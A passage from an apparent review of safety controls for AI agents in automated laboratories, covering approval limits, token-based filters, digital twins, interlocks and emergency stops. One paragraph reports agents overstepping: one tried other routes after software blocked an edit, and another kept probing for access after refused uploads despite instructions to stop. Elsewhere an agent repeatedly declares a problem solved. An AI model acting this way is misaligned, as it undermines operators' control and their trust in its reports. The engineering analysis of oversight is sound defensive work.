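Because the physical campaign measured every well, it couldn't show how well the agent chooses when it has to skip some. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated instrument that returned the stored measurement for whichever well the agent selected. They ran 23 campaigns at nine budgets from 1 to 28 injections, with three campaigns per budget except at 20 and 28, which had one each.

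With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it succeeded every time. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one AI model, Claude Opus 5, and one plate, so even the 14 successes at budgets of eight or more are weak evidence of how the agent would do on other reactions. Random choice is also a weak baseline. The team did not compare the agent with a fixed schedule or with Bayesian optimisation, either of which might have done as well with less computation.

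The most useful result for campaign approval came from the single run with 28 injections, where the agent had enough budget to measure everything. It worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection. One run is too few to establish a pattern, but it suggests that a budget may affect how an agent searches as well as when it stops. Someone who approves a generous budget to be safe may get a slower search, so Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert set the number deliberately and state whether speed or full coverage matters more.

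### Operational limits and chemical hazards

Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The software controls which requests reach the instrument but doesn't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical hazard assessment before a person approves the limits.

This gap mattered little in their campaign because chemists had already reviewed the plate of reactions, in a step separate from the approval panel, and people had prepared it. The agent could waste instrument time or use up a sample, but it couldn't mix anything.

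The team plans to extend the system so that the agent selects the next reaction condition to prepare. The same panel would then be inadequate, because a researcher could approve the objective, the wells and the budget without learning which chemicals the agent might combine. Approval would also need to include limits on combinations.

### PhysKit and missing settings

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysKit, a set of instructions and software for agents that work with physicists. Before a campaign that uses real equipment, the user and the agent agree on an allowed range for every instrument setting. They base the safety limits on levels the equipment can sustain rather than its absolute maximum.

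PhysKit rejects any proposal with a setting outside its range. It also rejects a proposal that leaves out a required setting, instead of filling in a default. This rule is valuable because a default may be harmless in one experiment and dangerous in the next. The software can't calculate the ODD's c₁(x) if the temperature is missing, and a missing value should never count as a pass. The same should apply when a sensor stops reporting.

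The team used PhysKit to set up a spectrometer that uses defects in a diamond to detect signals from a tiny water sample. They gave the agent an ordered list of eight tasks and safety limits, including caps on the strength and duration of microwave and radio pulses. The agent had to find the working settings itself. It ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours without supervision and took its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours. According to Reed and colleagues, an expert needs about ten hours of focused work to set up the same instrument.

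Campaign limits suited this case because asking a physicist to approve each of the 151 experiments would have defeated the purpose of automation, and limiting settings to a set range could address the main risks to the equipment.

But the experiment also exposed a weakness in limits on individual settings. The agent used a microwave pump to strengthen the signal, and the measured frequency depended on how recently it had used the pump. After 30 minutes or more without pumping, the temperature and magnetic field at the diamond had shifted. Drift of some kind limited the precision of 25 of the 34 scored experiments, although the agent could not confirm that the pump was the cause.

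In a chemical reactor, a series of heating steps, each within its approved limit, could warm the equipment enough to make the next step unsafe. A campaign may therefore need limits on running totals, such as the energy delivered in the past hour, as well as on each command.

PhysKit also freezes the objective. Once the user approves the goals and the scoring program, the agent can't change either to make its results look better. But the approved score may still be a poor one. In another PhysKit campaign, run entirely in simulation, an agent searched for pulse sequences that protect delicate quantum states. On the approved score, the winning sequence's error was 753 times smaller than a published benchmark's. The score left out random disorder, and when the team added a modest amount, the sequence did worse than the benchmark. The agent had warned that the sequence performed poorly in other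 robustness tests, so the user had some reason for caution before accepting the result.

### AgentKerr and fixed limits

The limits in Toronto and PhysKit apply to one campaign. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (Leutner, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Mainz, Germany, whose limits stay the same for every experiment. The system, AgentKerr, operates a microscope that images skyrmions, tiny whirls of magnetisation that might one day store data. A fixed configuration restricts the values an agent can set, the size of each change, the waiting times and the length of pulses. Every command must pass a check against these limits, whichever agent sends it and even if it comes from code that the agent has written.

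Limiting both a setting's value and the size of each change is better than limiting only one. With both limits, an agent can't jump from zero to the maximum field in one command or exceed the maximum through a series of small changes. The approval threshold in Lightfall, the X-ray control platform, applied only to the size of each motor move.

A command within the limits can still ruin an experiment. In one AgentKerr run, the agent was turning striped magnetic patterns into round skyrmions and chose the length of each pulse itself. Its seventh step wiped out the skyrmions, although the pulse was within the safety limits. The agent made new ones and carried on. The same mistake would have been far more serious with a sample that took a month to prepare.

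In their short paper, Leutner and colleagues describe the system as work in progress and do not report how many commands it blocked. The design is useful, but the paper does not yet show how well the limits work.

Fixed limits also have to be wide enough for every experiment on the instrument, so they are too loose for many experiments. A microscope might tolerate a field that would destroy a particular sample. The best arrangement is to put each campaign's limits inside the laboratory's wider limits. A state is then permitted only if it falls within both, so approving a careless campaign limit can't override the limits on the equipment.

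Either kind of limit fails if the agent can rewrite the code that enforces it. *PUDA* (2026) describes software for connecting agents to laboratory equipment. An agent can choose from a set of named commands and supply the numbers, but it can't alter the device-control code during an experiment. A laboratory can also require human approval for riskier commands, such as those that heat a reactor or use up a sample.

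### When limits can replace separate approvals

Approving a campaign's limits is enough when the approver would accept every experiment those limits allow. Accepting the typical experiment isn't enough, because software that optimizes yield will often push a setting to its limit.

One practical way to check the limits is to consider their extremes together. The chemist in the example may accept 80 °C, 1.5 millilitres of liquid and diethyl ether as a solvent, but not all of them in the same sealed vial. If so, the temperature ceiling should depend on the solvent. This check won't find every problem (the bleach and acid reacted at room temperature and a moderate volume), so the chemist still needs the table of combinations.

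The software must also be able to measure whatever the limits refer to. "Keep the mixture stable" is useless as a limit if no sensor can detect instability, but the software can enforce a maximum temperature if the thermometer is in the right place.

Campaign approval therefore suits repeated measurements of finished samples, calibration, and tuning a familiar reaction with known ingredients. It is a poor choice for reactions between substances that nobody has combined before, because the approver can't list unknown hazards. Those experiments should keep their own approval gates, even if one approval covers the rest of the campaign.

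A laboratory can also start with tighter control and relax it later. In the overnight campaign with 24 reactions, the chemist could approve the first six individually at 6 p.m., check the early temperature readings before leaving, and then let the software choose the remaining 18 within the limits. This may reveal a forgotten limit while there is still time to add it, though it doesn't prove that the later reactions are safe.

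Someone should also check the equipment before each campaign. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that can run an optimisation campaign only after a technician has completed the robot's setup. The technician has to do this at the robot's own computer, so a remote agent can't certify that the vials are in place.

### Changes that should reopen the gate

Some changes to a campaign need no new safety approval. If the temperature ceiling drops from 80 °C to 70 °C, every state still permitted was already permitted before, so the software can apply the change immediately. The chemist may still want to know about it, since a tighter limit can alter the search and make the results harder to interpret.

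Any change that permits something new should go back to the approver. For example, adding a new reagent to the list of ten substances creates ten new pairs, and the approver has to consider all of them as well as the reagent's own hazards. The approver also needs to check the waste bottle, which may already contain something that reacts with the new reagent.

A new objective should require new approval even if the limits stay the same. A chemist might approve a ceiling of 80 °C for a campaign to find the mildest conditions that work, expecting most reactions to run much cooler. If the objective changes to finding the highest yield, the software may run reactions at 80 °C all night. The limits already permitted this, but the chemist may not have thought carefully about it.

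A larger budget gives more chances for something to go wrong, even though no single experiment becomes more dangerous. If each run independently has a 1% chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 18% over 20 runs and 26% over 30. More runs also use more reagent and produce more waste. The approver can allow ten extra injections from finished samples with a single click, but should check the ventilation and waste capacity again before allowing ten extra reactions that give off gas.

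Replacing equipment can also invalidate a limit. A fill volume of 1.5 millilitres that suits a 2-millilitre vial would overflow a 1-millilitre one. The limits should therefore specify the equipment they depend on, so that the software can pause the campaign if someone changes that equipment.

Repeated faults are another good reason to stop and ask. In *La Agente Óptima*, the same fault twice in a row puts the robot into a state that requires a person. The software treats two faults as the same if they have the same type and involve the same device, even if details such as volumes and times differ. It saves the count, so restarting the server doesn't clear it.

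When the software requests a wider limit at 3 a.m., the laboratory can continue the campaign under the old limits, without waking anyone or granting the request, for as long as those limits allow useful work. If the budget runs out before anyone answers, the run should stop and wait. In the morning, the request should show the chemist what would change, what has happened so far and the reason for the request.

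## Automatic checks that release, block or escalate an action

Campaign limits protect a laboratory only if something compares each command with them. Few people could do that consistently for hundreds of commands a night, but software can. It releases a command that passes every check and blocks one that breaks a limit. If the checks can't determine whether a command is acceptable, the software can escalate it by holding it until a person decides.

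Only the escalated commands meet an approval gate. Nobody looks at the ones that the software releases.

### From script to token

One of the most detailed working examples is at Duke University, where an agent runs experiments on trapped ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules). *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent writes its own programs for ARTIQ, the software that controls the instruments. Operators therefore can't approve a fixed list of routines in advance.

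The agent connects only to a program called the safety filter. No request reaches the instruments unless the filter has issued an authorization token for it. For a script, the filter works through four steps:

1. It searches the text for forbidden operations, such as functions that would start other programs on the laboratory's computers.
2. If it finds none, it runs the script on a separate computer where software models replace the instruments. This simulation produces a line-by-line record of what the script would make the hardware do.
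3. It compares the frequencies, voltages and pulses in that record with the limits an operator has set for each device.
4. It issues a token if every value is within its limit and blocks the script if any value is outside. If the script uses a device with no listed limits, or the simulation can't reach a clear result, the script waits for an operator.

The simulation matters because a dangerous value may not appear in the script's text. Suppose an operator caps a laser at 50% power, and a script starts at 10% and adds 10 percentage points before each of the next seven pulses. No line sets a power above 50%, but the sixth pulse reaches 60% in the simulation, so the filter blocks the script.

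Each automatic token works once, and only for the exact request that was checked. If the agent changes even one digit after the check, the token no longer matches and the changed request must start again at step one.

The most sensitive operations, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage, always need a token from a person, even when the numbers look harmless. Switching off the trap's radio-frequency field also needs approval, because all the ions escape and someone has to reload the trap. So does every command to an instrument the simulator doesn't model, such as a waveform generator that drives a magnetic coil.

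A human token can cover several uses and stays valid between sessions unless an operator revokes it. This is practical when an agent has to adjust the same coil repeatedly. But a large quota can become outdated, like any approval given well in advance.

The agent can't use some hardware at all. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs from a separate power supply that the agent isn't connected to. This is stronger protection than the filter because it doesn't depend on a check working correctly.

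### Measurements that change the next step

The simulation follows only one path through a script. Real experiments count photons to learn the state of an ion, but the simulated counter always returns zero. A script might set a laser to 20% power if the count is zero and 90% otherwise. The simulation would record 20%, which is within the 50% cap. In the real experiment, the ion may glow, and the laser would then go to 90%, above the cap.

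Simulating every path quickly becomes impractical. A script with *n* measurements that each have two outcomes can have 2ⁿ paths, so ten measurements can produce 1,024 paths and twenty can produce more than a million. If a measurement decides how many times a loop repeats, the number of paths may have no fixed limit.

Wang and colleagues therefore restrict automatic approval to scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements made during the run, and the filter rejects any script where it detects such a dependence. The restriction didn't affect their calibrations, because every operation in them is fixed before the first reading. The agent can still respond to results by writing another script, which then goes through its own check.

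The restriction would be more of a problem in chemistry. A titration, for example, adds acid until the mixture reaches a chosen pH, so the measurements determine how much acid the pump delivers. A laboratory could handle this by capping the total volume at the pump while the protocol runs. The cap would apply on every path through the protocol, including those nobody simulated.

### Approvals that outlast the limits

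To save time, the filter stores a digital fingerprint of each script that passes. If the agent later submits an identical script, the filter matches the fingerprint and issues a new token without running another simulation.

The stored approval remains valid when the limits change. An operator might approve a cap of 80% in the morning, then lower it to 50% at noon after noticing damage to a mirror. A script that reached 70% in the morning would still get a token in the afternoon. To prevent this, the operator has to cancel the stored approval by hand, because the filter doesn't detect the change or identify the scripts it affects.

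Wang and colleagues decided not to simulate every stored script again after each change, because this would take too long during routine tuning. A faster alternative might be to store the highest and lowest values that each script sent to each device. The filter could then compare those values with the current limits before issuing a token.

### How often the filter stops legitimate work

If an automatic check often rejected good experiments, people would have to review too many of them, or staff would turn the check off. Wang and colleagues tested the filter on 631 realistic calibration scripts, and it approved all of them. The 95% upper bound on the false-rejection rate is therefore about 3/631, or 0.5%, for scripts of the same kind.

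That result is much better than that of the AI checker, which flagged 43% of correct biology protocols, although the two systems performed different tasks. The safety filter decides by comparing numbers with fixed limits, without using a language model. The 631 scripts also covered standard procedures such as cooling the ions and scanning laser frequencies. The filter is designed to exclude experiments that adapt to measurements during a run, so a laboratory that legitimately runs such experiments would see many more rejections.

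Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own filter with adversarial scripts, and these tests found gaps that they have yet to close.

### Permission tiers without individual tokens

Sputtering machines coat a surface with atoms knocked off a block of material called a target. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, gave an agent control of a sputtering machine to make mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each at most a few nanometres thick.

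The agent has a digital key with one of three access tiers. A Read key gives access to 12 tools for inspecting the machine. A Recipe key adds four more for checking, uploading, starting and aborting a recipe (the machine's term for a protocol). A Manual key adds direct commands to individual devices. For these mirrors, the agent had a Recipe key. The control software checks the tier on every call, and interlocks apply to the agent's commands as they do to an operator's.

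Once the agent has a Recipe key, it can start one recipe after another without asking anyone or getting a token for each operation. This is simpler than the Duke system because the laboratory doesn't need a simulator that reproduces every device. But the key permits a type of action regardless of its contents, so a recipe with 30 pairs of layers needs the same key as one with 300.

A new target or a new pair of materials requires human authorization. This gate is sensible because the deposition rates measured for ruthenium and carbon are a poor guide to how two other materials will behave. However, the operator applies the requirement as a written rule, and the control software doesn't enforce it. The laboratory could strengthen the gate by listing the approved pairs in the software and requiring a human token for any other.

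Penkov founded and owns the company that sells the control software, and the team reports that nobody has deliberately tried to break its protections. Still, the design has an advantage because it doesn't rely on the agent to restrain itself. Agents overstepped in 2026 even in ordinary laboratory work. The agent in Lightfall tried two other routes after software blocked an edit, and the agent in the sputtering laboratory kept checking for access after three refused uploads, despite instructions to stop.

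### Treating an experiment as a transaction

When a bank transfers money, its database either completes both halves of the transfer or leaves both accounts unchanged. *Safe-SDL* applies this idea to laboratory operations in six steps.

The agent first requests a change, such as adding a reagent to a reactor. The system then locks the equipment involved so that no other agent can use it, and records the current sensor readings. Next, it simulates the operation in a digital twin, a software model that the laboratory keeps synchronized with the real equipment. It tests the prediction against the limits of the operational design domain. It executes the operation only after this test, and stops if the readings differ too much from the prediction. Finally, it confirms that the equipment has reached the intended state and releases the lock.

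The simulation has to cover the whole action, not just its final state. In an invented example, a robot adds a reagent to 1 kilogram of mixture at 25 °C, and the temperature must not exceed 80 °C. The reaction releases 160 kilojoules of heat, and the mixture takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If the robot adds all the reagent at once and the reaction finishes before much heat escapes, the temperature rises by 160 ÷ 2 = 80 degrees, to 105 °C. If the robot adds it steadily over 30 minutes, the reaction releases heat at about 89 watts, and a cooler that can remove 150 watts keeps the mixture near 25 °C. Both versions eventually give the same product at the same temperature, so a check on the final state would pass both.

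*Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an agent proposes injecting all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a spike of 300 °C, the software rejects the request, and the agent changes the plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over half an hour. The paper's illustrated timeline of this case explains the method well, but it includes no measurements, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the method works.

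A digital twin can also be wrong. In the invented example, the slow addition is safe only if the reagent reacts about as fast as it arrives. If the reaction starts late, unused reagent builds up and may then react all at once. *Safe-SDL* recommends simple models for routine operations and more detailed ones for new materials or extreme conditions. But for a new reaction, nobody may have measured how fast it releases heat, so even a detailed model may depend on a guessed value.

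The comparison with databases is also weak because a database can restore the old balance after a failed transfer, but a robot can't take a reagent back out of a mixture. The steps before execution are therefore much more valuable than trying to reverse the operation afterwards.

### A digital twin in use

VERID, a Google system described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, requires a simulated run before the robot carries out a block of commands. It keeps a record of every item on the robot's work surface, including the volume in each well and the number of unused pipette tips, and runs the commands on a copy of the current record. The simulation can find an empty well or a closed lid that the agent has overlooked.

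In one trial, an agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two groups of four. A person reading the protocol would probably have missed the 0.8-millimetre difference.

*LabEvolver* (2026) describes another check that depends on the current state of the laboratory. It combines three tests of a proposed action *a* in a state *s*:

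Γ(s, a) = Γ_interface(s, a) ∧ Γ_procedure(s, a) ∧ Γ_physical(s, a)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the action goes ahead only if it passes all three tests. The interface test checks that the command is well formed, the procedural test checks that it fits the progress of the experiment, and the physical test checks that it is feasible. For example, a well-formed command to pick up a pH meter fails the procedural test if the robotic arm is still holding a test tube. The software then sends an explanation to the agent, which can plan again.

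### Checking that an action really happened

Software may accept a command that has no effect. In the sputtering system, the control software accepted a badly formatted command to a power supply and discarded it without recording an error, so the agent's software reported success while the supply stayed off. Penkov and colleagues recommend following every command that changes a device's state with a second request that reads that state.

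If the connection fails after the agent sends a command to open a valve, the agent can't tell whether the valve opened, and sending the command again might repeat the action. The sputtering system therefore retries only requests to read information, and the agent has to check the valve before deciding what to do.

### RABIT's rules and their measured results

Programmers at a University of British Columbia chemistry laboratory have sometimes broken the glass door of a dosing machine by leaving out the command that opens it. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software that catches such mistakes in scripts written by people. The same checks would apply to a script written by an agent.

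Before forwarding a command, RABIT checks it against 11 general rules and four that apply only to one laboratory. The rules prevent a robotic arm from entering a machine whose door is closed, for instance, and a heater from going above its limit. After the action, RABIT compares the state the devices report with the expected state. If either check fails, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.

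To test RABIT, a collaborator posed as an inexperienced programmer and introduced 16 potentially unsafe changes into experiment scripts. RABIT caught eight (50%). After the team improved it, RABIT caught 12 (75%), and adding a simulator that checks the arm's path raised the total to 13 (81%). RABIT raised no false alarms during the tests.

The team improved RABIT after seeing these faults, so the initial 50% is a better guide to how it might do on new faults. With only 16 faults, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their results as the detection rate in everyday use.

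Before the team added the simulator, the improved version caught all six faults that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of three that would have wasted chemicals. RABIT also failed to detect when an arm continued an experiment without picking up a vial. The gripper had no sensor to detect the vial, so adding a rule about it would not help until someone installed one.

The basic checks add about 0.03 seconds to each command. The simulator adds about two seconds, mainly because of its graphical display. That is a long delay for a single arm movement, but over the 9,365 hardware steps of AutoDNA's longest demonstration, which lasted nearly seven days, it would add just over five hours.

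Setting up the rules takes work and introduces errors. One researcher from the laboratory spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team then spent another four correcting the description. The researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus in one coordinate. A check that relied on that coordinate could let an arm hit the object it was supposed to avoid.

### Reviewed drivers in PUDA

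PUDA limits what an agent can tell instruments to do. Each instrument has a driver, the program that turns a command such as "dispense 50 microlitres" into electrical signals. An engineer decides which of the driver's functions an agent can call, and the rest stay hidden. Before sending a command, PUDA checks that the command exists, that no required value is missing, and that each value has the right type and falls within the permitted range.

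Human review therefore happens mostly before the experiment, when someone examines the driver. One review covers every later use, so a mistake left in the driver affects all of them. An agent can help improve a driver, but people must review the new version and restart the program before any agent can call it.

An agent using PUDA can only combine commands that engineers have provided, which makes the system easier to check than one where agents write arbitrary code, but less flexible. The Duke agent, by contrast, could create a new sequence of laser pulses in an afternoon without changing the list of permitted devices.

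These systems also respond differently when a check fails.

| System | What software checks before an action | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Duke ion trap | Simulated hardware values against limits | Blocks the script, or holds it for a person if the software can't judge it |
| Sputtering system | The tier of the agent's key, and the interlocks | Refuses the call |
| VERID | A simulated run from the current state of the equipment | The agent revises its plan |
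| LabEvolver | Command format, procedure and physical feasibility | The agent gets an explanation and plans again |
| RABIT | Rules about the state of each device | Stops the experiment and alerts the user |
| PUDA | Command names, values and ranges | The agent gets an error message |

### Commands within limits can still make a bad experiment

All of these checks can establish that a command satisfies written rules, but a command that passes may still produce a poor result. In the sputtering experiments, one recipe passed validation with no warnings and produced mirrors whose layers repeated at intervals about 20% too long. Carbon was building up 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. X-ray measurements revealed the spacing error, and the agent reduced it to 2.3% and then 0.8% in two corrected recipes.

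On another occasion, the machine completed an entire recipe on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor could detect that it was missing. Penkov also found that the configuration file had swapped the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves. A recipe that specified argon would have passed every check and released nitrogen. Penkov corrected the labels before the mirror experiments began. With other gases, the same mistake could have been dangerous.

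VERID's simulation missed a different kind of fault. An agent was diluting four dyes in 11 steps, each meant to halve the concentration. For three of the dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The pipette was mixing at the bottom of each well, where the dense dye had settled, so it carried too much dye into the next well. The simulation tracked volumes correctly but didn't model the settling. At a factor of 1.45 per step, the last well would be diluted about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold. The agent suspected poor mixing, and an operator found the cause by watching the video.

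Hardware checks also can't detect whether an agent is pursuing a sensible line of research. At Duke, the agent tried to cancel magnetic noise from the power supply by adjusting one amplitude and one time delay. It kept adjusting them after this had stopped helping, and repeatedly declared the problem solved. An operator had to suggest a different approach. When the team later put most of the scientific questions to the same model separately, it answered them correctly, so the difficulty was recognising during the experiment that the method was no longer helping.

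Chemical safety needs its own rules. *PUDA* states that its system doesn't certify chemical safety. Mixing bleach and hydrochloric acid, as in the earlier example, could pass all of its checks. VERID includes rules about which chemicals may mix, but its three case studies used only dyes and water, so they didn't test those rules.

Even the confirmation step can accept the wrong product. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, so the system went on to the next reaction. A second analysis method that is sensitive to molecular structure as well as mass can catch this kind of error.

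### Deciding what goes to a person

An automatic check should escalate a request when the software has no sound basis for a decision, such as when a device has no defined limits, a simulation fails or a pair of chemicals is untested. A command that clearly breaks a limit usually doesn't need to go to a person because the agent can correct it, as the agent using VERID did when it switched to seven pipette tips.

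The request should show which check the software couldn't complete. If a script uses an unlisted camera, an operator who isn't told that the camera is the problem may reread laser settings that the software has already checked. At Duke, the operator can then approve that one script or add the device to the configuration with suitable limits. Adding the device prevents the same question from coming up again, but it also tempts a busy operator to set very wide limits.

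A request that gets no answer should leave the equipment as it was. In *La Agente Óptima*, if a person cancels a request to set up the robot, or the request times out, the software applies none of the changes and the robot returns to its previous state. The software also rejects any attempt by an agent to use controls reserved for operators, so an agent can't take the robot out of service.

Sending fewer requests to a person saves time, but it can let more dangerous plans through. In the earlier example of 200 plans, four of them dangerous, a reviewer who caught 80% of the dangerous plans took 20 hours and missed 0.8 on average. Suppose software instead releases 180 plans, blocks two and escalates 18. It blocks two of the dangerous plans because they break a limit, escalates the third because it uses an unlisted device, and releases the fourth because no limit covers its danger. The reviewer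 needs less than two hours, but the laboratory now misses 1.2 dangerous plans on average, because the software released one and the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the one it escalated.

The comparison changes if the reviewer is less reliable. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, a reviewer reading all 200 plans would miss about 3.5 dangers, while the software and reviewer together would miss about 1.9. Automatic checks therefore help more where people approve requests carelessly than where the checks replace a careful expert.

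The laboratory could also use some of the 18 hours it has saved to check a sample of the released plans for missing limits. If someone then added a limit covering the fourth danger, the software would block three of the dangerous plans, and the average number missed would fall to 0.2.

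## Monitoring, interlocks and emergency stops

A command that passes every automatic check can still cause trouble once the equipment starts. A needle may block, a cooler may fail, or a reaction may give off more heat than expected. Safety then depends on a person or an automatic system noticing the problem and responding before it does harm.

### From a sensor reading to a human response

For a researcher to fix a fault during a run, a sensor has to detect it, and software has to recognise the reading as abnormal and send an alarm. The researcher then has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act in time. Suppose alarms go off for 95% of faults, and the researcher notices 80% of the alarms, correctly diagnoses 80% of the faults behind them and acts in time on 90% of the correctly diagnosed faults. The researcher would then handle only about 55% of all faults (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 ×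 0.9), even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the A-Lab in Berkeley handles problems overnight. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, work halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from home, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

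This arrangement is reasonable for a jam because the robots have already halted, so a slow response mainly delays the work. A camera can also show a jammed rack, but it is much less useful for spotting contaminated powder, and a student at home can't pick up a broken crucible.

Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation*, use "care" to mean the work people still do to keep automated laboratories running, including restocking, monitoring and handling errors. They argue that this work limits how many experiments a laboratory can run at once, and propose a laboratory that recognises its own condition and adapts. For example, if a robot dropped one of several sample plates, the system might ask the user whether to cancel the experiment or continue with the remaining plates. It would then either clean up or skip the steps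 for the lost plate.

The proposal would let the user respond faster, because they would get a diagnosis and a choice instead of a camera feed. But it is an untested design, and the software would have to detect that the plate had fallen. It would also need a default action in case nobody answered, since cells on the remaining plates would keep growing.

### An illustrative race against a runaway reaction

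In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases heat even faster. Take an invented reactor at 60 °C that already contains all its ingredients. A cooler removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it, until the cooler fails. The temperature starts to rise by one degree a minute, and the rate doubles with every further 10 degrees, a common rule of thumb for chemical reactions. The time in minutes to reach a temperature T is:

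t = (10 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−(T − 60)/10))

t never exceeds 10 ÷ ln 2, or 14.4 minutes, however high T gets. The formula leaves out heat lost to the room and the ingredients being used up, so a real temperature would not rise forever. Half of the 14.4 minutes have passed when the reactor reaches 70 °C, a temperature that may not look alarming on a screen.

If the alarm sounds at 70 °C, 7.2 minutes remain. The response times below are also invented.

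| Step | Researcher asleep at home | Researcher awake nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Software confirms the reading and sends an alarm | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Researcher notices it | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Researcher logs in or reaches the controls | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Researcher works out what is wrong | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Researcher acts | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

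The sleeping researcher is nearly eight minutes late. Even an alarm at the moment the cooler failed would not leave enough time.

The nearby researcher seems to have a minute left to act, but the reactor is already at about 96 °C and heating by 12 degrees a minute. The reaction is producing 12 times as much heat as it did when the cooler could control the temperature, so restarting the cooler probably wouldn't be enough.

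A robot collision leaves far less time to intervene. An arm moving at half a metre per second reaches a rack 10 centimetres away in 0.2 seconds. Someone watching with a hand on the stop button might need half a second to react, and people become less vigilant when they watch for rare problems.

A real accident left people about as little time to respond as the invented reaction. *Explosion at T2 Laboratories*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an explosion at a Florida chemical manufacturer on 19 December 2007. At 1:23 p.m., staff called the owners to report a cooling problem and ask them to return. One owner went to the control room to help. The reactor burst at 1:33 p.m., killing that owner and three operators and injuring 32 people.

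The explosion at T2 shows the risk of relying on a phone call, although T2 was not a self-driving laboratory. It was making a petrol additive in a 2,500-gallon reactor, which can store far more energy than a vial. Even people who reached the control room within ten minutes could not prevent the explosion, and the call brought an owner into danger.

The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, said T2 had failed to recognise the runaway hazard despite several near misses in earlier production. An operator who thinks a cooling fault will only spoil the batch has little reason to evacuate. T2's 175th batch exploded. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for incident-free runs, the 174 batches before it would have put the upper bound on the risk of an explosion at about 1.7% per batch, which is far too high for an accident of this kind.

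### Stopping an agent

Laboratories use the word "stop" for controls that do very different things.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Refuses its further requests | Work that an instrument has already started |
| Stopping the machinery | Halts dangerous movement by cutting or controlling power | Chemical reactions, heating and gas release |
| Making the materials safe | Cools, vents or contains them | Slow changes, such as a sample losing quality |

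According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the emergency stop on the Toronto chromatography system withdraws the agent's permission to run experiments, refuses new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent until a person releases the stop. It does not interrupt an injection already under way.

This makes sense for that instrument because each injection uses a tiny amount of finished sample and follows a seven-minute programme. On a heated reactor, the same button might leave the heater on.

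Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so it is unknown whether a request that passed the software's checks just before someone pressed the button would still reach the instrument. The team also doesn't say whether the stop cancels runs waiting in the instrument's queue, which can hold 20. At seven minutes each, a full queue would keep the instrument busy for at least 140 minutes.

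The campaign also provides no evidence that the stop would stay on if the server restarted. The program that checks the stop runs in the same service as the agent, so one fault could affect both. The team says it has not tried a campaign in which a set condition pauses the work and a person then decides whether to continue.

A laboratory could answer most of these questions in an afternoon with blank samples. Staff could press the emergency stop button while the queue was full, press it again as the agent submitted a request, and restart the server before releasing the button.

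### Stopping machinery

*Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, sets out how a machine's emergency stop should work. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions, but without interfering with protections such as fire suppression. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not restart the machine.

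A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for robotic arms:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 brings the arm to a halt in a controlled way, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also halts the arm in a controlled way but leaves the power on.

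The standard, as reproduced in JVL's motor manual *MAC050*, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 is useful for a routine pause, but it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could make the arm move again.

The best stop category depends on what the robot is doing. An arm about to crush someone's hand may need category 0. If the arm is carrying an open flask of acid, a controlled stop may be better because a sudden stop could spill the acid.

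The motor manufacturer Kollmorgen distinguishes an emergency stop from an "emergency off", which disconnects the electrical supply to protect people from hazards such as electric shock. In a chemistry laboratory, this could also turn off a needed cooler.

### When cutting power makes matters worse

In the runaway example, a stop button that cut power to the whole bench would turn off the cooler and start the 14-minute countdown.

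Stopping a stirrer can also be dangerous. In the earlier example of a robot adding reagent to 1 kilogram of mixture over 30 minutes, the reaction released 160 kilojoules in total. If the stirrer stops but the pump runs for another ten minutes, the new reagent may collect in a layer without reacting. Restarting the stirrer could then make this reagent react almost at once, releasing about 53 kilojoules, a third of the total, and warming the mixture by 27 degrees.

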